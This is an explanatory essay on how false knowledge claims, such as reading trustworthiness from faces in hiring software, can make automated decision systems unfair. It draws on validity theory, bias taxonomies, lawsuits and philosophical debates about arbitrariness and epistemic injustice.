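# Epistemological validity and bias: how false knowledge claims can make an AI system unfair

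## What does it mean to say that bias lies in what a system claims to know?

Employers, lenders, insurers and police forces use software to judge people. The software often scores a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as ability, risk or character. The score depends on the claim that this quality can be known from evidence such as a résumé, a voice or a face. Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, and a system is epistemologically valid if its claim to knowledge is true. When the claim is false, the system can treat people badly even if its makers used balanced data and the code works as intended. Some researchers regard this fault as a form of bias.

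A system's knowledge claim is what the people who build it, sell it and act on its output say it finds out about a person, and from what evidence. A premise is any assumption that must be true for that claim to hold. The argument that false premises should count as bias comes from writing on hiring software, above all *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022), and hiring also provides the clearest example.

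### A score for trustworthiness

Imagine a tool that scores job applicants' trustworthiness from video interviews. An applicant answers recorded questions on webcam, and software turns her facial movements into a score between 0 and 100. The employer rejects everyone who scores below 60.

Real products have come close to this invented tool. HireVue, a US company, sells video-interview software to large employers. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, listed "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence" among the things the company said it could measure. Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job at the pharmacy chain CVS in January 2021 and later sued CVS. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023), he alleged that HireVue sent interview videos to Affectiva, a firm whose software analyses facial and vocal expressions, to track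 smiles, smirks, fear and contempt, and that employers then received an "employability" score. Possible interview questions included "What does integrity mean to you?" Baker argued that this amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to use. CVS settled, as HR Dive reported, so the allegations never went to trial. HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments early in 2020.

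Getting from a moving face to a rejection letter takes at least five steps.

1. The face shows an inner state. When the applicant's smile comes late or her eyes narrow, she feels something in particular, say unease, and a camera can pick up which feeling it is.
2. The state indicates a lasting trait. Unease in a twenty-minute interview is the mark of an untrustworthy person, and not of someone who badly needs the job.
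3. The trait predicts job performance. Trustworthy people do this particular job better.
4. The score captures the trait. The number rises and falls with trustworthiness, and not with the lighting, the applicant's age or her practice in front of webcams.
5. The score justifies rejecting someone. A result below 60 is a good enough reason to turn a person away.

This way of taking a score apart comes from educational testing. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) wrote that interpreting a test score "always involves an argument, a chain or network of inferences", leading from the score to a statement or decision. Each inference rests on assumptions. Kane expected most problems to come from doubtful assumptions, especially hidden ones, because mistakes in logic are easier to find and fix.

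Kane gives the example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college openly assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the algebra skills calculus requires, and that the cutoff score is set correctly. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course teaches algebra effectively and that the students who passed the test would have gained little from taking the course. The placement system fails if the remedial course is useless, no matter how well the test measures algebra.

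The trustworthiness tool can fail in the same way. If narrowed eyes have no steady connection with unease, the tool has only recorded movements of the skin around the eyes, and the employer cannot infer anything from them about the applicant's honesty. This holds even if unease is a sign of bad character and bad character makes for bad work.

If the software reads expressions perfectly, and expressions are connected with job performance only through feelings and character, then in a simple linear model the correlation between score and performance is the product of the correlations along that chain. In an invented example, the correlations are 0.5 between expression and feeling, 0.4 between feeling and trait, and 0.3 between trait and performance. None of these would seem hopelessly weak in a study of human behaviour, but their product is 0.06, which means the score accounts for less than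 half of one percent of the variation in performance. If any one of the correlations is zero, the product is too.

A broken chain means that the employer's reasoning no longer supports the conclusion, but the score may still be useful. The software may have picked up something else that goes along with good work, such as ease with computers. The score would then help predict good work without measuring trustworthiness. Even a high correlation would not settle whether rejecting people on this ground is justified. Kane noted that decisions based on scores also rest on value assumptions about which outcomes are worth having and what is worth giving up for them.

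### The vocabulary of measurement

Social scientists have long had terms for these difficulties, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought to computer science. Trustworthiness is a construct, a quality that people can't observe directly and have to infer from other things. Socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending are constructs too. In the invented tool, facial movement is a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. Proxies can also stand in for outcomes, as when an employer uses supervisors' ratings in place of job performance.

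Choosing a proxy always involves an assumption, which can cause harm even when every measurement is correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. But Black patients had worse access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. In one model that researchers examined, only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Accurate cost records would not have prevented this, because cost did not reflect need equally for both groups.

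Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as its makers intend and using it for a given purpose. It is therefore a property of an interpretation and a use, not of the software itself. Software that tracks facial movement might work very well for animating a cartoon and be worthless for hiring. A federal judge in Massachusetts drew a similar distinction in *Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase*, another lawsuit over HireVue interviews. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?*, the judge dismissed the lie-detector claim because the applicant had shown only that the interviews could work as lie detector tests if an employer used them for that purpose, not that the employer was doing so.

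Construct validity is the part of validity that matters most for a knowledge claim. A score has it if the score measures what its makers say it measures. Researchers gather several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and also check two related properties, reliability and predictive validity.

| Term | The general question | The question for the trustworthiness tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the same person get the same score when nothing relevant has changed? | Does an applicant who scores 72 on Monday score about 72 on Thursday? |
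| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Do people with a record of fraud mostly land near the bottom? |
| Content validity | Does the measure take in what belongs to the construct, and nothing else? | Does facial movement belong to trustworthiness at all, and where do kept promises come in? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | Do they agree with a well-tested measure of honesty at work? |
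| Discriminant validity | Does the score avoid measuring things outside the construct? | Does it fall when an applicant is merely nervous? |
| Predictive validity | Does the score forecast a later outcome? | Do high scorers turn out to be better employees a year on? |

(Face validity, despite its name, has nothing to do with faces. Jacobs and Wallach call it a "sniff test".)

Reliability is the easiest of these to check, and its absence is a bad sign. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much between the two years. Consistent scores, however, are much weaker evidence that a tool measures what it is supposed to measure. A tool that scored applicants' trustworthiness by the distance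 between their eyes would give each applicant nearly the same score every time, but the score would not measure trustworthiness.

Agreement between measures can mislead in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with one that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. It uses arrests as a proxy for crimes, so its scores would probably match those of other tools that do the same. Two face-reading tools from rival vendors might likewise agree on most applicants only because both vendors started from the same idea about faces.

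Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as part of construct validity, though not all traditions do, and they say it mainly concerns how useful the scores are rather than what they mean. A score could predict job ratings quite well and still measure something other than trustworthiness. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that construct validity is always a matter of degree. Calling a premise "false" is therefore a little too absolute for many real cases, where the premise holds weakly, or only for some people.

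In discrimination law, a practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but selects members of one protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a markedly lower rate. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 200 women and 200 men sit the trustworthiness interview, and 57 women and 60 men score above the cutoff, the selection rates are 28.5 and 30 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.95. If only 30 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.5. A disparate-impact audit compares a system's outcomes between demographic groups in this way. The auditor needs to know only who belonged to which group and who passed, so the result does not depend on what the employer claims the score measures.

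### The argument of Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury

When they made their argument, Mona Sloane worked at New York University, Emanuel Moss worked at Cornell Tech and the research institute Data & Society, and Rumman Chowdhury directed machine-learning ethics at Twitter. Chowdhury had also founded Parity, an algorithm-auditing company, as The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) noted. Chowdhury told The Markup that plenty of people were willing to "call something an audit" and collect the money with no standards. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury begin by asking what an audit should cover.

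In practice, few employers rely on a single hiring model. One tool finds likely candidates on social media and urges them to apply, another searches their applications for qualifications, another tests aptitude or personality, and another compiles a profile for the hiring manager. Each tool works from the output of the one before it, so an auditor who examines only one will miss faults that come from earlier tools.

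Sloane and colleagues illustrate this with a company that wants to hire more women. It uses one tool to contact candidates and another to rank their résumés against the job description. The company audits the ranking tool and corrects biases in how it treats gendered language. But if the outreach tool discriminates against women, the ranking tool is "only as unbiased as the model before it". For example, if the outreach tool brings in 900 men and 100 women, and the ranking tool passes exactly one in ten of each, the ranking tool has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, but the shortlist has 90 men and 10 women.

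Faults like these come from data or the choice of model, and engineers know roughly how to repair them. They can contact different people or retrain the ranking tool on different text.

The third tool in the paper's series is an "emotion detection" system that judges candidates' trustworthiness from a video interview. It has a different kind of fault from the first two, which according to the paper lies in its "epistemological roots". These are the claims to knowledge it relies on, here that one can "know" a person's inner emotional state from outward signs such as facial expressions or pupil dilation.

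Better data would not fix this. Suppose the vendor discovers that its training videos include hardly any older women, and adds several thousand. Someone still has to label whether the person in each video is trustworthy. If the labellers judge by the face, the model learns to copy their guesses, and the new videos only help it do so more evenly across ages. A more powerful model would copy the guesses more exactly.

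The health-care software's designers were trying to measure something real, and they could have used evidence about patients' health instead of cost. A better proxy would have reduced the fault. But if faces carry no information about character, no choice of facial measurements will help, and the vendor can only give up the claim. This contrast is probably the best way to see what the argument about roots adds to the familiar complaint about poor proxies. The distinction is not perfectly clean, though, because choosing labels is a decision about data and also the point at which the premise enters the system.

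None of this would matter if outward signs did reveal inner states. Sloane and colleagues say that claims to read inner states this way "have largely failed to demonstrate scientific validity", that experiments have not replicated them, and that they don't support vendors' promises about job performance. The evidence they cite is uneven. On job performance, they cite a 2015 paper by Sven Kepes and Michael McDaniel, which, according to its title, finds that researchers have overestimated how well conscientiousness predicts performance. That paper concerns whether a trait predicts good work, not whether a face reveals the trait. The argument also relies heavily on the much larger literature on reading emotion and character from faces.

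Sloane and colleagues next consider the common defence that a tool works "as intended". They argue that nobody can assess a system by that standard if the intention rests on an invalid claim about how appearance relates to performance. The makers of the trustworthiness tool intended to identify untrustworthy people from their faces. If faces do not reveal who is untrustworthy, no code could do this. An auditor could still confirm that the software records eyebrow movements accurately and scores equal movements equally. That would not show that faces reveal trustworthiness, just as checking that a horoscope program places the planets correctly would not show that planets influence careers.

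HireVue's announcement of January 2021 shows how easily a limited finding can be mistaken for a broader one. The company reported that an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the auditors read HireVue's documentation for a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders about possible improvements, but did not analyse the company's data independently or evaluate its models directly. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that the auditors had asked to concentrate on one use. Even a far more thorough check of fairness between groups would not have shown whether the assessments measured the qualities that HireVue said they measured.

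In the same announcement, HireVue said it dropped visual analysis because software had become so much better at analysing language that the visual part "no longer significantly added value". This reason concerns predictive power. HireVue did not say that faces fail to reveal character, so its reasoning would allow visual analysis to return if a future model could predict more from video.

The authors conclude that audits which check only for disparate impact or gender balance in the data can neither detect nor correct a false knowledge claim. Sloane had put this worry more bluntly in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, writing that audits can "legitimize technologies that shouldn't even exist". The three authors want auditors to examine a system's premises as well, and they offer a matrix of questions for doing so. They think a study of construct validity is not enough on its own, because it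 may take the construct at face value. It can establish that a questionnaire measures personality consistently without anyone asking where the idea of a fixed personality came from or what its critics have said. They expect the same approach to work outside hiring, on software that scores "risk" in policing, health care and insurance.

They use their central term, "epistemological roots", in two senses. They first define it as the claims to knowledge that a system makes, but in the matrix it also covers the origins and intellectual lineage of the assumptions. For example, they trace tools that infer personality from tone of voice to theories of personality types and to physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from facial or bodily appearance. A claim can be true or false whether its history is disreputable or respectable, so it is clearer to call what the vendor asserts the knowledge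 claim and to keep "epistemological roots" for the theory or tradition behind it. Descent from physiognomy is a good reason to suspect a claim, but showing that the claim is false takes evidence about faces.

The authors call their article a "perspective" and its matrix "a proposal". The emotion-detection tool they discuss is hypothetical, and they ran no experiment on any such product. They establish only that if a system's knowledge claim is false, an audit confined to data, models and group outcomes cannot show that the system is unbiased. Evidence that a given claim is false has to come from elsewhere.

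Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury also changed their argument as they revised it. Their short workshop paper for a conference on human-computer interaction, *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (2021), did not define epistemological roots. It called a system that operates "as intended", when the intention rests on pseudo-science, "a fundamentally broken system". A revised preprint with the same title, also from 2021, added the definition and replaced that verdict with the statement that such a system "cannot be assessed" by whether it operates as intended. The 2022 article keeps the new wording.

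The revised complaint is about the test rather than the tool, which makes it easier to defend. A tool that rests on a false theory might by luck pick good workers, and it would then be strange to call it "fundamentally broken", but no auditor could certify that it does what its makers intended. The workshop paper also traced Humantic, a product that profiles candidates from their résumés and social media accounts, to physiognomy, while the article traces it to the theory of personality types. The workshop paper uses "bias" in the singular and the later versions use "biases", but all versions cautiously put the word in quotation marks when they apply it to a system's epistemological roots.

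## Is a false premise a kind of bias, or only an error?

Someone can agree that nobody can read trustworthiness from a face and still deny that face-reading software is biased, if they take bias to mean treating some people worse than others. Suppose the software passes 100 of every 1,000 women who apply and 100 of every 1,000 men, and turns away honest people at the same rate in every ethnic group and at every age. An employer who buys it wastes money, and good applicants lose jobs they should have had, but no group does worse than another, so on this view the software is useless but not biased.

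The objection that a false premise is only an error fits the ordinary use of the word "bias". Whether it succeeds depends on whether a false premise differs from the kinds of bias researchers already recognise, and on whether an error that affects everyone equally can still be unfair.

### Errors that do not average out

Statisticians use "bias" for an error that persists however often you repeat the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If you measure someone many times with an accurate ruler, the small errors cancel, so the average approaches the person's true height. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles does not remove the error.

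A face-reading tool can make both sorts of error at once:

score = real trustworthiness + fixed gap + accidents of the day

Accidents such as poor lighting or a bad night's sleep cancel out over many interviews. The fixed gap is the difference between the score an applicant's face usually gets and her real trustworthiness. If she deserves an 80 and usually gets a 50, her gap is −30, and she misses a cutoff of 60 nearly every time. Other women have a gap of +30. The gaps can average zero among women and zero among men, so comparing the two groups shows no difference, even though each person carries the same gap from one application to the next.

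An error can therefore be systematic for a person but balanced between groups. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision, and validity to the absence of statistical bias. The tool is biased in this statistical sense, but that doesn't settle the moral question, because a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy is biased in the same way and wrongs nobody.

Jacobs and Wallach take a more serious case from Human Rights Watch. The software behind Universal Credit, a British benefit, added up each claimant's wages over a month that began when the claimant applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and the system then reduced their benefit. The harm depended on when people were paid, not on their sex or ethnicity, so a comparison of women with men might well have shown no difference. Jacobs and Wallach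 still treat this as a harm that work on fairness ought to anticipate. The developers could have found it by moving the start of the month and checking whether a claimant's measured income changed.

### Where the fault fits among known kinds of bias

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early and influential classification by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, defines a system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against individuals or groups. Discrimination is unfair, in their view, if it denies someone a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. In their example, credit software is not biased if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but it is biased if it marks down people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has no bearing on creditworthiness.

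Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that existed before the software. Technical bias comes from the design, including attempts to put human judgements into a form that a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances change.

A false premise about faces fits their definition quite well, since the definition covers individuals as well as groups and depends on whether the grounds of a decision are reasonable. It does not fit neatly under any one of their three headings. The belief that faces show character is far older than computers, which makes it preexisting, but turning that belief into a score between 0 and 100 is a technical step. An engineer cannot tell whether a fault can be repaired just from knowing where it came from.

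A later classification, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), is more useful here. It describes two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. Her co-worker trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and notices that it seldom predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects more women's records, but the predictions don't change. More data helped the smile detector because it had lacked data, whereas the hiring model had learned from raters' opinions instead of actual qualifications, and the new records contained more of the same opinions.

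Suresh and Guttag call the co-worker's problem measurement bias. It arises when developers choose or measure features and labels badly, a label being the answer that a model learns to predict. They distinguish it from five other sources of harm:

- historical bias, where accurate data reflect a world that nobody should want to reproduce
- representation bias, where the data include too few people of some kind
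- aggregation bias, where one model serves groups that need different ones
- evaluation bias, where the test data are unrepresentative
- deployment bias, where people use a model for something other than its purpose

In their notation, *X* and *Y* are the ideal features and labels, and the engineer wants to learn a function *f* that maps *X* to *Y*. A sampling function *s* selects some people, and the functions *r* and *t* turn the ideal features and labels into the ones the engineer can get. Representation bias is a fault in *s*, and measurement bias is a fault in *r* or *t*. Collecting more people changes only *s*, which is why the co-worker's extra records did not help. The false premise that faces reveal trustworthiness concerns *f* itself, because it assumes that *X* carries information about *Y* at all. The framework does not represent that assumption separately.

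Work on fairness often takes its assumptions for granted. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates what a system observes and what it decides from a "construct space" of meaningful qualities that nobody can observe. It shows that different methods for making decisions fair need different assumptions about how those qualities relate to the decisions. If a method's assumptions are false, its mathematical guarantee of fairness gives an applicant no assurance of fair treatment.

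*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest match to the false premise but does not call it bias. It reviews 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which AI systems failed and caused harm, and divides the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. Impossible tasks may be practically impossible, because no usable data exist, or conceptually impossible, because there is "no plausible connection between observable data and the proposed target". The paper's leading example of conceptual impossibility is inferring character from appearance.

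*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) puts the same example under "epistemic rigor", which is whether the background knowledge behind a project is sound. It separates this from methodological rigor, which is whether people apply their methods correctly. A team can have methodological rigor without epistemic rigor, and correct statistics will not make up for a baseless assumption.

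A false premise is therefore a distinct fault, though "error" or "dysfunction" might name it as well as "bias" does. Calling it an error need not make it trivial. Raji and colleagues begin with Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

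*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) adds a practical reason for keeping the category separate. Developers who find a disparity between groups commonly retrain the model with a penalty for unequal results, but if the model does not predict what they intended, they have to go back to how they formulated the problem and may have to ask whether the task suits prediction at all. Retraining a face-reading tool with such a penalty would distribute its mistakes differently without making fewer of them.

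### Would the fault survive perfect data?

A fault comes from a false premise, rather than from ordinary bad measurement, if it would remain even with all the data the developers could want and a model that found every pattern in them.

"Perfect data" has to include true labels for this to work. The US health software used the cost of care as a proxy for need. More cost records, however accurate, would not fix its fault, just as more ratings did not fix the co-worker's hiring model. The developers also need a correct record of how sick each patient is. With that record, a perfect model would find the sickest patients and no longer have the fault.

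Nor was this repair out of reach. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, whose 2019 study Jacobs and Wallach retell, exposed the bad label by comparing the software's predictions with patients' health, which the model had not used. The same kind of information could have gone into a better label. (It would not have tested the designers' other assumption, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme. A very sick patient might gain little from it.)

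Suppose the face-reading vendor had true labels from an infallible record, which showed that 80 percent of applicants are trustworthy. Suppose also that trustworthiness is unrelated to faces. Then 80 percent of applicants are trustworthy whether they smile late, narrow their eyes or do neither, and *P*(trustworthy | face) = *P*(trustworthy) = 0.8 for every face. The best possible model would therefore give every applicant a score of 80, and the employer could not use the scores to rank them.

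If the premise is false, the wide spread of scores in a working product must come from something else, such as the labellers' impressions of faces or accidental patterns in the training videos. If the premise were only nearly false, a perfect model might give scores between 78 and 82, and a cutoff of 60 would reject nobody. True labels fix the health software, but they make the face-reading tool give everyone the same or nearly the same score.

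Other systems fall between these two. British officials used software to look for welfare fraud, and Coston reports that it treated any inaccuracy in a claim as a sign of fraud, even an honest mistake. True labels would help, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish. On predictive policing, Raji and colleagues say that accurate data about when and where crimes occur do not exist and never will. Both systems would pass the thought experiment, but there is no available way to repair them.

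| System | What its labels record | Effect of more data of the same kind | Effect of true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile detector with few women in its data | Smiles | Repairs the fault | It already has them |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Cost of past care | None | Repair the fault |
| Looking for welfare fraud | Inaccurate claims | None | Would repair it, but intent is hard to establish |
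| Forecasting crime | Reported crimes and arrests | None | Would repair it, but nobody can collect them |
| Reading trustworthiness from faces | Labellers' impressions | None | Every applicant gets the same score |

The experiment works less well when there is no settled fact for a true label to record. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University said their software could predict criminality from a face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality was the bias in the category itself. Police and courts help to decide who counts as a criminal, so even a perfect record of convictions would contain their prejudices. A perfect model would learn those prejudices, which are a real pattern in the behaviour of police and courts.

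The word "conceptually" in Raji and colleagues' phrase is also open to question. Olteanu and colleagues similarly say that inferring personality from appearance can be a category error, a mistake about what kind of thing one is dealing with. But whether untrustworthy people smile later than others is an empirical question, and a good study could in principle find that they do. Raji and colleagues themselves concede that general arguments for impossibility sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds, and may need support from evidence of actual failures.

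### Are people owed good reasons?

The objection assumed that unfairness is always a comparison between people. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, challenges this with the example of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, and most of the later debate concerned that gap. Narayanan asks us to suppose that there had been no gap. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and one could object that a state owes every defendant better. In Narayanan's view, discrimination provokes moral intuitions more readily than other injustices do, which helps explain why this sort of complaint has received less attention than comparisons between groups.

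For the face-reading tool, the corresponding complaint is that rejected applicants are owed a relevant reason, and eyebrow movement isn't a relevant reason. Most of them would probably say this. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, think the complaint fails, at least against private employers and lenders. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces, and argue that the policy is silly but on its own wrongs nobody.

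They reach this conclusion by asking what makes a decision arbitrary. Their answer is that a lender acts arbitrarily if the evidence suggests that its method serves its own aims badly. Unpredictability isn't enough to make a decision arbitrary, since applicants have no general right to predict what an employer will do. A lack of rules can't be the problem either, because software follows rules. The complaint must be that the decision was unreasonable, and that requires some standard. Lenders might have a duty to serve society or the borrower, but then the wrong would be failing that duty, and arbitrariness wouldn't explain it. The remaining standard is the decision-maker's own interest.

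The rejected borrower's complaint now seems odd, because it implies that the lender owes it to her to make money more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think the lender has such a duty. They give the same answer to the objection that like cases should be treated alike. If a company's software selects Jane over Joe, who makes widgets just as well, the company has a worse method of finding widget makers than it could have. In their view, that is a problem for the company, which has no duty to Joe to fix it.

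Creel and Hellman's argument is convincing for the shoelace example, but they limit it to fields where nothing prescribes the criteria for a decision. They accept that criminal courts have duties of accuracy because so much is at stake. A benefits office that accuses someone of fraud seems closer to a court than to a hiring manager.

Creel and Hellman also accept that an employer can wrong applicants by breaking a promise, or perhaps by announcing criteria and then ignoring them, although they are unsure how far this goes. Suppose an employer advertises certain qualifications, interviews three people who have them, and then realises that the job requires something else. They doubt that the employer wrongs the three by hiring someone else. An employer that uses a face-reading tool is in a different position, because it still wants trustworthy people and tells applicants that it is assessing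 their trustworthiness, but it is not doing so.

Creel and Hellman judge arbitrariness by the evidence a decision-maker has. An employer does not act arbitrarily if it has good grounds for believing a vendor, even if the vendor's premise is false. Someone can therefore rely on a false premise without being to blame. The vendor was better placed to check the premise, so it may be more to blame than its customers.

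### The same people, everywhere

Creel and Hellman do find a wrong when many employers use the same tool. They note that by 2021 more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used HireVue. A thousand hiring managers, each with their own quirks, will reject different people, while a single system used in their place rejects the same people each time.

If ten employers each accept one applicant in ten, independently and at random, someone who applies to all ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten instead use the same face-reading tool, and it scores each face consistently, the same 10 percent of applicants are accepted everywhere and the other 90 percent are rejected everywhere. Each employer accepts the same share of applicants in both cases, and could accept women and men at identical rates. But when every employer uses the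 same tool, a fixed error in a person's score can keep them out of a whole labour market.

Competition between vendors may not prevent this. Machine-learning models often pick up accidental patterns in their training data, and models trained on the same data tend to pick up the same patterns. Creel and Hellman describe software that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which one type of scanner stamped on its images. Sicker patients were more likely to be scanned with that type. Similarly, if the few people from Williams College in a set of hiring data happened to be bad employees, a model trained on it might reject every later applicant from Williams, and so might a rival's model trained on the same data.

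The wrong here is exclusion from a large part of life's opportunities. It does not depend on a false premise because, as Creel and Hellman say, a tool that predicts well can exclude people just as widely. Such exclusion needs a justification, and a false premise makes matters worse because an employer cannot justify excluding people with a tool that does not serve even the employer's own aims. The argument also does not apply to a false premise that only one small firm relies on.

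Their remedy confirms that unfounded judgments are a separate problem. They recommend that employers keep several models of similar quality and choose one at random for each decision, so that an applicant whom one model always misjudges gets a chance with another. Doing this with several face-reading models would spread the rejections around, but employers would still be telling people, without any basis, that they were untrustworthy.

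### What the verdict does to a person

Some false premises have a history of being used to rank people. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces how physiognomists did this using faces and bodies. In the eighteenth century, Johann Kaspar Lavater taught that good people are handsome and bad people ugly. Cesare Lombroso later claimed to recognise born criminals by their facial structure. According to Andrews and colleagues, such theories helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation. They also report that a US model law for sterilising people with "undesirable" traits influenced Nazi legislation, under which more than 400,000 people were sterilised against their will.

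Andrews and colleagues write that "Wrong theories generate wrong interventions. Wrong interventions cause harm." This is not always true, since a wrong theory can be harmless if nobody acts on it or if it happens to lead to a sensible decision, but it is a good reason for suspicion. People who rank others by a false theory of human types have often put the same groups at the bottom, so we should expect a revived theory of that kind to produce uneven errors. But many false premises have no such history. Narayanan mentions hiring games that assess candidates by how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. If waiting has nothing to do with the job, the premise is false, but it has never been used to rank races.

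The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people can also be wronged specifically as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when police disbelieve a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what is happening to them. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women found it hard to explain, even to themselves, what their bosses were doing.

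Both ideas apply loosely to automated judgement. An applicant who says she is honest is giving testimony about herself, and an employer who believes the score instead gives that testimony less credit than a camera-based assessment. She may also lack the vocabulary to contest a pattern in her facial movements. However, Fricker's central cases depend on prejudice against a social identity, and a tool that errs equally across groups does not single out any identity. Her account applies directly where a premise expresses contempt for a group, and only by extension elsewhere.

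Narayanan thinks that many harms that people describe as discrimination stem from a lack of explanations and appeals. Even a formal appeal may not lead to a real review of the decision. Raji and colleagues report that in Idaho, where faulty software cut disabled people's Medicaid assistance, the officials who reviewed appeals would say that questioning its results was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

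A false premise can also make a decision harder to challenge. If software accuses a man of benefit fraud, he can produce pay slips, but a woman whose face earned a low score for trustworthiness has no document that would disprove it. Her references might show that she is honest, but if the employer accepts the premise, they merely conflict with the score. To overturn the score, she would have to refute the theory behind the tool, and few job applicants can commission a study. However, a system with a true premise can be just as hard to challenge, so this ground, too, applies to only some false premises and also to some true ones.

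Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt come closer to addressing the false premise itself. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they proposed that organisations should have to justify high-risk inferences about people before acting on them. An organisation would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences that seemed unreasonable. They proposed this as a reform of data protection law, but it also expresses the moral idea that people have some claim over the conclusions others draw about them.

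Creel and Hellman's argument also challenges this idea, because it is not obvious why an employer who may choose by shoelaces may not choose by bad inferences. One answer comes from their own example, in which a lender refuses Jane Doe a loan because its records wrongly show that she once filed for bankruptcy. Creel and Hellman explain that a right to an explanation helps her because it lets her correct the record. Unlike the shoelace policy, the trustworthiness score is a claim about a person. If Jane has a legitimate interest in correcting a false entry about her finances, she surely has one in correcting a false entry about her honesty.

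### Why not draw lots?

The lottery is a good test of these grounds because it ignores merit as completely as a worthless tool does. Narayanan has called some hiring products "elaborate random number generators". Yet people often think of lotteries as models of fairness, so the face-reading tool cannot be unfair simply because it ignores merit.

Creel and Hellman observe that someone may have a good reason to hold a lottery, namely the belief that an equal chance is the fairest way to distribute something scarce. A person who loses can still complain that a decision so important to him should have been based on something about him. If the lottery is for jobs, this complaint is strongest when the applicants differ greatly in how well they would do the work, and it has little force when 200 people could all do it well and there are 20 places.

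Consent explains less of the difference between the two procedures than it seems to. Conscripts do not agree to a draft lottery, yet many people consider a lottery the fairest way to run a draft. Applicants do, in a sense, agree to a video interview, but they click the button because they need work and do not know that the score is worthless. Their agreement would mean more if the employer told them the truth, so the false claim is largely what undermines it.

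Two hypothetical employers help separate making a false claim about applicants from selecting them by their faces. The first secretly draws names from a hat and tells the losers that an assessment found them untrustworthy. Everyone had an equal chance, and next month's draw will be a new one, but the losers can still justly complain that the employer lied to them about their own character. The second employer announces that it will interview the people whose eyebrows move least, and admits that eyebrows have nothing to do with the job. Applicants might find this ridiculous or humiliating, but the employer has not called anyone untrustworthy.

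A low score for trustworthiness can stigmatize an applicant because it is a claim about her character. It can stay in a file, and a recruiter may believe it. Losing a lottery carries no such stigma, because neither she nor anyone else learns anything about her from it. An employer could reduce the stigma by keeping the score secret and deleting it afterwards, but this would hardly be better for the applicant, who would still have lost the job because of a false account of her character and would never find out.

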